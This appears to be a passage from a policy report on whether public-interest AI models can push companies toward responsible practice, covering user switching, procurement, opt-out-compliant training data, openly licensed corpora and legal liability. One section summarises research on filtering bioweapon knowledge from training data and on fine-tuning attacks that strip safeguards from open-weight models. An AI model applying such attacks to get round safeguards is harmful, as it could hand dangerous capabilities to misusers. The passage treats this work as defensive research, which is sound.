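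The most direct test of a public rival is an experiment that Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered before collecting data. They planned to show about 5,000 Americans a series of AI assistants that differed in provider, performance, access and price. Half would see only private providers, and the other half would also see a public one. Comparing the two groups would show how many people who chose the public assistant would otherwise have chosen a private one, and how many would have used none. The registration contains no results. It also doesn't list data sourcing or labour among the features, so the experiment may not show whether people want a more ethical assistant, even if it shows whether they want a public one.

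### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

The clearest case of users punishing an AI company over ethics began on 27 February 2026. The Pentagon had blacklisted Claude's developer, Anthropic, for refusing to loosen its safeguards for military use, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI then announced a deal that would effectively replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified systems, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Some social media users urged people to abandon ChatGPT.

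Many consumers switched from ChatGPT to Claude, at least for a weekend. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, tracked both apps using data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, and from Saturday to Tuesday they averaged three times their level over the previous month. Claude's US downloads grew 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% and then 25%, so some of the new users were willing to pay.

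These percentages make the movement look larger than it was. Lee did not say how many people uninstalled ChatGPT, and a normal day's uninstalls are a small fraction of an app's users. ChatGPT's daily US app users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but the usual weekend lull may explain much of that fall, since they were only 2% below the previous week's level. Visits to its US website were down 17%. ChatGPT still had 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, and its worldwide daily users rose 3% on Monday.

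Claude had also been gaining before the dispute. Digiday reported that it ranked 131st among free iPhone apps in the United States on 30 January and spent most of February in or around the top 20. ChatGPT had been losing market share for longer. Three weeks before the dispute, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini app had grown its share from 14.7% to 25.2%.

#### How long it lasted

By June, Claude's app had twelve times as many daily US users as at the start of the year, while ChatGPT's had 12% fewer, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). But the share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT". Someone who uses both may still cancel a ChatGPT subscription, so OpenAI could have lost revenue that these figures don't measure.

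It is hard to tell how much of the later growth came from the dispute. People may have tried Claude because of the news and stayed because they liked it. Zou found that in June Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of American AI users but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, which suggests that product quality mattered a great deal.

Trust in Claude also seems to depend on using it. In the same survey, 76% of its users placed it among the three companies' products they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. People who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to start using it, but if use does create trust, that trust is poor evidence about company practices that users can't see.

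#### Why this case was easier than most

The weekend is good evidence, and the strongest there is, that some AI buyers will act for the sake of others, because most of the people that limits on military AI would protect were not Claude subscribers. But the motives were mixed. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so some people may have switched more to oppose the administration than to reward a safeguard.

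Users also had little to find out, because both companies' decisions were public, the news coverage explained them, and a comparable chatbot was free to download. By contrast, customers who wanted to punish a company for using pirated books would have to learn which companies had used them and whether the alternative was any better. Even a well-documented scandal may not give customers such a clear choice if every large company has done something similar.

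Anthropic, another commercial developer, gained most. Its Claude models are closed, and it does not publish their training data. Gemini's US downloads also rose 9% that weekend, though Google had taken no part in the dispute. The customers who left OpenAI therefore put pressure on it over military contracts, but they gave no company a reason to document its data or pay annotators more. A public-interest developer could benefit from a similar scandal only if ordinary people knew about its model and found it easy to use.

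### What developers choose

Software developers can compare models more carefully than most consumers, and they often choose on behalf of thousands of users. In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. "Open" here means open-weight, so the 79% does not measure demand for public-interest models.

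Among developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to run closed models in production (73% versus 54%), but company size made little difference for open models.

Developers' most common complaints about open models concerned running them: the cost of infrastructure or computing (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%). Only 17% thought the models performed too poorly. That low figure may be accurate for the open models companies build, but it is little evidence of how well Apertus performs.

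Mozilla then compared the teams that had stopped using open models with those that still used them. Cost came up about equally often in both groups, as did compliance, but operational difficulties distinguished the teams that had stopped. If developers were leaving because they worried about the legality of a model's data, compliance should have come up more often among the teams that left. However, compliance is a broad category, and a few teams with serious copyright concerns could easily go unnoticed among many that were worried about data security.

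Developers care about some of the terms on which they get a model. In Mozilla's report on their reasons for choosing one, cost and privacy came first, while 31% named licensing terms and 26% named ownership. Privacy, licensing and ownership concern the safety of the buyer's own data and what the buyer may do with the model, but a model with a permissive licence may still have been trained on pirated data.

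Familiar brands also have an advantage. Frank Nagle, an economist who studied the use of open models, found that developers usually chose closed ones "even when an open model both performs better and costs less", ITPro reported. They did so partly because they had built their work around a particular model's behaviour, and partly because companies felt safer with a well-known name. Many of these buyers seem to have trusted a large company, whereas Hansmann expected buyers who can't judge quality to trust a nonprofit.

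#### Cheap models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to hundreds of competing models through one connection. Its rankings offer some idea of what developers reward when they can switch models very easily.

In August 2026, eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those, according to Mozilla. Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 3)* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places early that month. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 was first, and DeepSeek had two of the five. Use of Tencent's Hy3 had grown more than tenfold after the company released the model's weights.

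Price explains these rankings better than ethics does. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), an investor research report, found that developers were replacing expensive frontier models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. Chinese models' volume on OpenRouter grew sevenfold between March and August. Some developers may also have valued being able to move an open-weight model to their own machines or to another host. But lawful or documented training data can't have attracted them, since none of the notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with its full data recipe.

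A later price increase may offer a cleaner test. On 16 August, DeepSeek began charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for its output. If customers had chosen it mainly for its price, many should have switched to something cheaper in the following months.

TBPN Digest (2026), a weak source, put OpenRouter at only 1–2% of the world's language-model traffic in February. Open models are overrepresented on OpenRouter because businesses that use OpenAI or Anthropic usually buy from them directly. Its rankings also count tokens, and one company's coding agents can use more of them than thousands of people asking questions.

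Open models can take a large share of traffic without taking much revenue from the leading companies. Mozilla estimated that they handled about a third of AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers evidently will leave an expensive developer, so market discipline can work on price, but there is no sign in the rankings that they leave careless developers for careful ones.

### Governments as customers

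Governments can reward responsible practice as a matter of policy, and the Swiss canton of Ticino has come closest to doing so when choosing a language model.

The canton's translation tool came from Artificialy, the local AI firm, and originally used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Mistral had not released Mixtral's full training data. Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the canton's computer centre, said in EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* that Apertus's documentation was an important reason for switching to it. "As a public administration, we feel obligated to use ethical software applications," he said.

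Ethics was only one of the canton's reasons for using Apertus. It also wanted to keep confidential papers in its own data centre and reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Artificialy's chief executive, Luca Gambardella, said that the firm would not have chosen Apertus without good results. In the firm's tests, the small version of Apertus scored 90% before Artificialy adapted it for translation and 94% afterwards, compared with 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout.

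Belotti also seems to have thought that the training data met a stricter standard than they did. He said the data were not copyright-protected and their owners had released them for AI training. The developers of Apertus only honoured opt-outs, which is weaker because many authors never express a preference. If a conscientious official can misunderstand a fully documented model, buyers will need labels that are simpler and more reliable than a long technical report.

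The purchase supports Apertus, but its effect on commercial developers was tiny. About 100 employees were due to test the system before the canton offered it more widely, and it replaced a Mistral model whose weights were free to download. The purchase therefore gives Mistral little reason to publish its data.

#### What a city would give up

Liip, a Zurich digital agency, has unusually good evidence of what a public body might give up by choosing Apertus. Its chatbot, ZüriCityGPT, uses the city's official web pages to answer questions. For eight months from September 2025, Liip (2026) ran one version on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and another on the larger Apertus, with otherwise the same software and documents.

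| Liip's measure | Apertus | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 82% | 81% |
| Good answers | 55% | 72% |
| Faithfulness to the source documents (average score) | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The models were equally likely to give an acceptable answer, but GPT-4o-mini gave many more good ones. Apertus tended to be wordy and sometimes failed to answer in the user's language. It did better than GPT-4o-mini on some questions. Asked about the rules at Zurich's waste dump, for example, Apertus gave a detailed answer, while GPT-4o-mini replied that it couldn't answer. The faithfulness score is harder to interpret because Liip's method also penalises a model for declining to answer when the information is available.

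Liip described its comparison of the OpenAI and Apertus versions as a practical report, and it was not a controlled trial. The OpenAI version handled over 39,000 conversations and the Apertus version 3,400, with different people asking different questions over time. When Liip put the same 20 questions to both models at once, all the answers were acceptable. The main service still ran on GPT-4o-mini.

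Liip's figures give a rough idea of how much a purchasing rule would have to favour documentation to change which model wins. Suppose a city marks bids out of 100, ignores price, and awards the marks for quality in proportion to each model's percentage of good answers. If 10 marks depend on documented training data, GPT-4o-mini wins by 64.8 to 59.5. If 20 do, Apertus wins by 64 to 57.6. The result changes when documentation is worth about 15 marks, which is a lot for something residents will never notice. OpenAI could also win the contract back by documenting its data, which is the response supporters of public AI hope for.

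#### Could public purchasing supply the missing demand?

Such a rule would have more influence than Ticino's decision. Belotti cited no regulation that favoured documented data, only an obligation the administration felt, and his successor may feel differently. A published rule that covered every school, hospital and office would let a company estimate how much business it stood to lose. The rule should probably award marks for documentation rather than require it, since a requirement would exclude almost all of the strongest models and leave officials with few bidders.

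Governments could use their purchasing to create demand for lawful data and fair labour, which private buyers mostly do not. This is more promising than relying on consumers to investigate how their chatbots were made, particularly if officials have the right to inspect a developer's records. But in the earlier worked example, a company matched its rival's practice only if it would otherwise lose more than 15% of its customers. A few Swiss public offices make up far less than that, so many governments would have to set the same requirements and be willing to buy elsewhere. For now, they could do this for translation, but it would be much harder for work that needs the best available model.

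Governments can also use their purchasing power to weaken responsible practice. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the company would not loosen its safeguards, while OpenAI gained a contract. A company that sells to both a defence ministry and a city council may therefore face opposite demands, and the defence ministry is likely to have a much larger budget.

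## Showing that a responsible practice works and what it costs

A public model can also influence companies that lose no customers to it, by demonstrating that a practice is feasible and how much it costs. This matters most when a company has told lawmakers that the practice is impossible or ruinously expensive.

OpenAI made this kind of argument to a UK House of Lords committee inquiring into large language models. In written evidence published in January 2024, the company said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It argued that copyright covers almost everything people write, and that a model trained only on century-old books and drawings would not meet modern needs.

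That statement is harder to refute than it looks. A blog post with a Creative Commons licence is still under copyright, but its author has given everyone permission to use it. A developer who trains on such posts is therefore using copyrighted material, with permission and without paying. The word "leading" also makes the statement harder to refute, because a public developer may be able to show that permitted text is enough to train a useful model without showing that it is enough to train one of the best.

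A finished model is also weak evidence of how much a responsible practice reduces performance. Apertus honours opt-outs and trails the best commercial models, but its developers had far less money and computing power than OpenAI, so the gap does not show how much performance was lost to the opt-outs. Measuring that loss requires training two models that differ only in whether they follow the practice.

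Proof that a responsible practice is feasible matters most for data sourcing and safety, where a company can plausibly say that the practice would make its model worse. Some other practices don't need this proof. For example, companies can clearly pay annotators more, and the dispute is about who should bear the expense.

### Training with and without opted-out websites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included opted-out data. They measured the difference in performance within each pair, which they call the data compliance gap.

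Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. Common Crawl is an archive of the web, and its crawler follows a site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the visit. A newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in 2023 may therefore have years of older articles in the archive. Fan and colleagues checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025 and removed the pages of sites that had blocked the AI crawlers on the researchers' list, which included those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. This removed 8% of the tokens. News, health and science sites were prominent among the biggest losses.

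They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of the data, using 100 billion tokens and the same design both times. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole news industry opting out, which cut the data by roughly another 4%. They ran all three models through ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training data | Average of ten tests | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
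|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Without opted-out sites or news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The compliant model's lead in the first column comes entirely from Winogrande, a test in which the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence, so guessing earns about 50. On the other nine tests, the compliant model was slightly behind. Differences this small are probably noise, which suggests that removing opted-out sites had no clear effect on general performance.

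The loss was so small partly because websites republish each other's text. Filtering reduced the share of documents with a run of 50 words matching a New York Times article only from 0.354% to 0.267%, mostly because other sites had republished the newspaper's work. The same copying weakens publishers' opt-outs. A robots.txt file applies only to the publisher's own website, so a newspaper that opts out can still have its articles end up in a compliant model through copies on other sites.

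#### Where compliance did cost something

The compliant model did worse on factual questions that drew on tables, lists and databases ("structural" knowledge) and on those that used false statements people had written to mislead a model ("adversarial" knowledge). Fan and colleagues suggest that medical and scientific sites hold many of the missing tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods.

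In a second experiment, the researchers took a compliant model near the end of its training and continued training it on either compliant data alone or compliant data plus opted-out pages about news, medicine, or mathematics and science. Only the medical pages gave a consistent gain. In the longer version of the experiment, which used 1.7 trillion tokens in all, adding these pages raised the score on questions from biomedical research papers from 61.4 to 63.0 and the score on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. In the shorter version, with 100 billion tokens, the biomedical score did not rise.

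The opted-out medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion for mathematics and science and 1 billion for news. Medicine may have stood out partly because of this difference in size.

Compliance also had a small benefit. When Fan and colleagues gave the models the openings of New York Times articles, the compliant model reproduced slightly shorter stretches of the original. It also answered 27.5% of questions about the articles correctly, against 28.9% for the non-compliant model, where guessing would score 25%.

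#### What a small model leaves open

The larger Apertus model has 47 times as many parameters as the ones in this study, and it trained on 150 times as many tokens as the main pair. A small model cannot retain much detail, so it may not have learned the facts on the missing pages even if they had been included. Larger models memorise more, so leaving out those pages might harm their performance more. The study also could not measure any effect on scientific reasoning, because models as small as the ones it used can barely do it.

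The 8% figure is for January 2025 and will grow if more owners opt out. The experiment without news publishers is reassuring about one industry, but it does not show what would happen if medical publishers and programming forums also opted out.

The study's senior researchers also led the Apertus project, so they had some reason to hope for a small gap. But they reported the losses, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment on the same public data.

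For now, the study makes it hard for a company to argue that honouring opt-outs would ruin a general-purpose model. A company that wants to sell a medical assistant has a better argument, although it could pay medical publishers for a licence.

### How the Apertus team prepared its data

The Apertus developers applied the same opt-out rule to a training run of 15 trillion tokens. The Apertus technical report (2025) describes each step in enough detail for another developer to copy it, and the team published its scripts.

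The team applied *opt-outs* first. It selected the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text. In January 2025, it downloaded the robots.txt file of every selected site it could still reach. If a site blocked at least one of the AI crawlers on the team's list, the team deleted that site's blocked pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and about 4% of the data in other languages.

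This rule interprets opt-outs broadly. The team found that 82% of the English documents it removed came from sites that had blocked OpenAI's crawler, so site owners who objected to OpenAI also kept their pages out of Apertus, perhaps without knowing it existed. The rule is lenient in other respects. The team did not check sites outside the top million, and it treated a missing robots.txt file as permission.

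The team next used software to remove *personal data*, replacing email addresses, IP addresses (which identify computers on the internet) and international bank account numbers with markers. It skipped this step for mathematics and computer code, where the software raised too many false alarms. This kind of search misses names and medical histories because they follow no fixed pattern. The team also trained classifiers to recognise toxic text in nine languages and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each, except in some collections that already had strict filters.

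#### Making a model forgetful

The last step changed the training itself. A language model normally learns to predict every token in its training data, and it may learn to recite passages that appear often enough.

To prevent this, the Apertus team used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the calculation. Training minimises

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

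where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The 50 tokens before xᵢ determine whether it counts, so an exact copy of a passage has the same gaps every time. The model gets no practice at filling those gaps. When it starts to recite the passage, it has to guess at the first one and is likely to wander off.

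The team tested this by planting passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, in the training data. Each passage appeared between 1 and 128 times. The team then gave the finished models the start of each passage and scored how closely their continuations matched the original, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.18 however often a passage had appeared, no higher than for passages the models had never seen.

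The method fails when a text exists in many slightly different copies. A different line break is enough to move the gaps, so a token hidden in one copy is visible in another. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from classics such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. No author loses money when a model recites Shakespeare, but popular news stories also circulate in many slightly altered copies, and Fan and colleagues found that these texts slipped past the opt-out filter.

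#### A higher price in post-training

The drawback of compliance was clearest in post-training, where the team set a stricter standard. It accepted only datasets whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use, and excluded material from providers that had opted out of AI training.

To measure how this affected performance, the team fine-tuned a partly trained version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on Tulu 3, a public collection of example questions and answers, with and without the forbidden parts. Without those parts, the score on one version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 51.3% to 25.3%, about the score expected from guessing. On a less strict version, it fell from 53.8% to 39.1%, so some of the damage may have been to how the model formatted its answers rather than to what it had learned. Scores for truthfulness, school mathematics and one programming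 test rose slightly.

The Apertus technical report presents this loss as necessary for responsible development. The team then assembled a larger mixture of permitted data, and the finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.9% on MMLU. The early loss was evidently not permanent, but the improvement can't all be credited to the new mixture, because the finished model also had 50% more pretraining and the test conditions may have differed.

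A company could fairly cite the first result as evidence that lawful data are expensive. But a company with the money to commission its own examples would find the same rules much easier to follow than a public developer does.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

A developer who removes opted-out sites still has billions of pages whose owners never gave permission. A stricter approach is to include only material that the law plainly allows.

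For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. The team came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and partners that included the University of Toronto and Ai2. All of the text had to be in the public domain or carry a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The collection includes research papers, US patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, old books, computer code and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

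Much of the work was checking whether licences were genuine. People often repost others' work under a licence they had no right to grant, a problem known as licence laundering. The team therefore picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. For ordinary web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices and inspected the 1,000 sites with the most text, because a notice may apply only to a photograph on the page.

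The team also excluded text written by other language models because it is unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can be openly licensed. The Apertus team, by contrast, included some synthetic examples in its fine-tuning data.

#### How good the models were

Kandpal and colleagues first compared datasets by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each. The model trained on their dataset, the Common Pile, beat those trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a good collection of ordinary web pages, won on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on the two that resemble school and university exams.

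They then trained two larger, 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each one with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

The first Comma beat its rivals, which included Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was particularly good at programming but lagged on two tests of everyday common sense, probably because the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages. The second Comma was competitive with an early OLMo, Llama 2 and DeepSeek's first general language model.

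Llama 2 was widely used when OpenAI gave evidence to the House of Lords, though it was well behind OpenAI's own GPT-4. The Comma models therefore show that a developer can train a useful model on text it has permission to use, but not that it can train a leading one, which OpenAI had said was impossible without copyrighted material.

#### Running out of text

The main obstacle to going further is a shortage of text. Cleaning reduced the Common Pile from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. To reach 1 trillion tokens, the team used many of its sources six times, and for the 2-trillion-token model it used some up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size as Comma and did better on most tests, trained on 36 trillion tokens. A developer who stretched the same mixture that far would repeat some sources more than 200 times, and a model learns less from each repetition.

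The supply of openly licensed text is growing, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. A developer who can't wait would have to buy licences. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote typical training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. No public developer has that much money, but some companies do, and they could train lawfully if they were willing to pay.

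An open licence is also weaker than real consent. A lecturer who put course notes under a Creative Commons licence in 2012 almost certainly did not have chatbots in mind. Many of these licences require credit to the author. A developer can give that credit when it publishes a dataset, but no one can reliably trace a model's answer back to the people whose work shaped it. None of these authors was paid for the use of their work in training. The 2024 Brookings proposal had asked for data that citizens agreed to share for this purpose, and the Common Pile does not meet that standard.

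### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering can also help make models safer. Since anyone can retrain an open-weight model to undo its safeguards, the Apertus technical report recommends filtering the data at the start.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject, in this case biological weapons, is harder to misuse. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

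The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for words on a long list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model classified the rest by whether they were actually about the dangerous subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. A milder version used the second stage for the final phase and removed only 5% of that phase's documents.

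Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. That share should be even lower for a larger model, because the computing power needed to filter a document stays the same, while the computing power needed to train on it rises with the number of parameters. For a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same text, the share would be below 0.1%.

#### What the filter achieved

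The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without. They tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original multiple-choice test was too easy, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that did not show the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

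The researchers then tried to teach the models the dangerous knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Those safeguards also failed when the researchers trained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, much as a business might train a model on its own documents. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

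The results have limits that matter for anyone who wants to make filtering a rule. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and a well-funded group could try much harder. Filtering also gives no protection if an attacker supplies the information. When given a relevant research summary, a filtered model used it to answer. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but no combination of safeguards resisted an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

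O'Brien and colleagues also did not try to build a competitive model. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, and an AI agent with a web browser could look them up. Filtering does little to prevent loss of control, because that risk does not depend on a body of facts that a developer can remove.

Filtering has a drawback that the general tests do not measure. Vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge as weapon makers, so a filtered model serves them badly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could give trusted customers a separate database of the missing material. The developer of an open-weight model would find this much harder because it cannot choose its users.

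Several leading companies had already mentioned that they filtered dangerous material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Their study published a method and its cost, so an official can now ask a company for the same details.

### How such evidence could gain force in law

Regulators, legislators and judges could each use this evidence, though in different ways.

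#### Regulators

The opt-out research applies to an existing European Union rule. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and honouring those reservations, including through "state-of-the-art technologies". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt.

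A public model can influence what counts as "state-of-the-art", because a company can hardly say that a filter is beyond the state of the art if a university has run it on trillions of tokens and published the code. The crawling commitment is narrower than what the Apertus team did, because it covers only what a crawler does when it visits a site. The team also applied later opt-outs to pages that others had collected years earlier. If European officials wanted to extend the duty to old crawls, they could use Apertus to show that this is practical and the work of Fan and colleagues to estimate how it would affect model performance.

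Under the Clean Water Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency can base pollution limits for a whole industry on the best available technology that the industry can afford, even if most factories do not use it. In *Kennecott v. EPA* (1985), a federal appeals court described the pilot plant as "a beacon to show what is possible". An AI regulator with similar powers could use a public model in the same way.

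Such evidence can also help companies resist stricter rules. If regulators use Apertus as the standard for good conduct, a company that honours opt-outs can say that it does as much as the most careful public developer. Authors who want to be paid for the use of their work would then have more difficulty arguing for it.

#### Legislators and copyright judges

Legislators can use this evidence when deciding how much freedom to give developers. In December 2024 the UK government consulted on a plan to let companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The small gap that Fan and colleagues found suggests that companies would lose little by honouring those opt-outs. But copies of New York Times articles survived the study's filter, which suggests that opting out would protect authors less than the plan seemed to promise.

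Evidence that a responsible practice works is less useful to judges in copyright cases. In the United States, companies defend training on copyrighted works as fair use, and the law lists four factors for judges to weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market. Whether the company could have trained its model on other data is not a separate factor, though it may influence how a judge sees the case.

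In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors but rejected the suggestion that rulings against AI companies in such cases would stop AI development. He reasoned that companies expecting to earn enormous sums would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as much as they claimed. This argument does not rely on a public model for support.

#### Negligence

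Proof that a practice is feasible could matter more in a lawsuit over an accident. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, a storm off the Atlantic coast sank coal barges that two tugs were towing. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews had missed the weather forecasts. Most tug owners at the time did not supply radios.

Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Following the usual practice of a trade is still evidence of reasonable care, but it is not a complete defence. The case for liability was stronger because a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and some tugs already carried one.

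A public model could help show a court that a precaution is practical even if few developers take it. If a terrorist used an open-weight model to help make a biological weapon, and victims sued the developer for failing to filter its training data, the developer might reply that hardly anyone filters. The victims could then cite O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtering took less than 1% of the total computing power.

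Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. For illustration, suppose a filter adds $5 million to the cost of a training run and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The filter reduces the expected loss by $50 million, ten times what it costs, so omitting it would be negligent.

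A court could use the published experiments to roughly estimate part of B, but they provide almost no evidence about the change in P. Nobody knows how much a filter lowers the chance of an attack, particularly when an attacker can find the same papers elsewhere. B should also include the model's lost usefulness to honest biologists. The victims would also have to persuade the court that the developer owed them a duty of care and should be liable for harm that a criminal chose to cause.

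#### Defective products

Product liability offers a second way to sue. Many American courts require a plaintiff who claims that a product's design is defective to identify a reasonable alternative design. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out this test in 1998. The alternative must have been reasonably available when the company sold the product and able to reduce the danger. Courts also weigh its cost and its effect on how well the product works.

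Courts have not yet settled whether product-liability law applies to AI models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed.

Where the test does apply, a fully open model would be unusually good evidence. An expert witness normally has to argue about how a different design might have performed, but with the data and code available, an expert could train the model with and without a safeguard and show the court the difference. The model's publication date would also help establish when the alternative became available.

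The company's best reply would be that a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which its makers never meant to be competitive, is not comparable to a frontier system. To answer this, the victims would need results from models closer in size to the company's own. The company may already have such results. American courts can order a defendant to hand over relevant internal documents before trial, and the victims' lawyers can use a public experiment to work out which ones to request.

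## Whether commercial developers have become more open

If public-interest models have raised companies' standards, the change should appear first in disclosure, the easiest practice to observe. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest record of what companies disclose. A team led from Stanford University published it in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

### How the Transparency Index works

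The researchers choose leading developers and ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each one's flagship model, awarding a point for each yes. The questions cover what went into the model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people get and use it. One of the original questions was whether the developer discloses the wages it pays data workers. Two researchers score every answer separately, and companies can contest the result. Points reward disclosure, not good conduct, so a company that disclosed very low wages would score higher on that question than one that paid well but didn't disclose it.

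| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' own search |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the developers |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven, the researchers' search for six |

The averages suggest that companies opened up and then closed again. That is only partly right, because the method changed each time.

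The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 questions, but they collected information differently. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) relied on what its researchers could find, while *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to file reports. Information that developers published for the first time during the 2024 exercise added 14 points to the average score, compared with a total rise of 21. This was real disclosure, since anyone can read the reports, but the companies made it at the researchers' request.

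Comparing 2024 with 2025 is harder because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine questions unchanged, added 55 new ones and made some of the old ones stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation".

The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025, with an average score of about 22. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points compared with 17 in the headline figures. That smaller fall still reflects both stricter questions and changes in companies' behaviour. Anthropic and Mistral had also stopped filing their own reports, and companies that don't file tend to score about half as much as those that do.

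Individual answers are better evidence than the averages. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to file, down from 74% the year before. However, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72.

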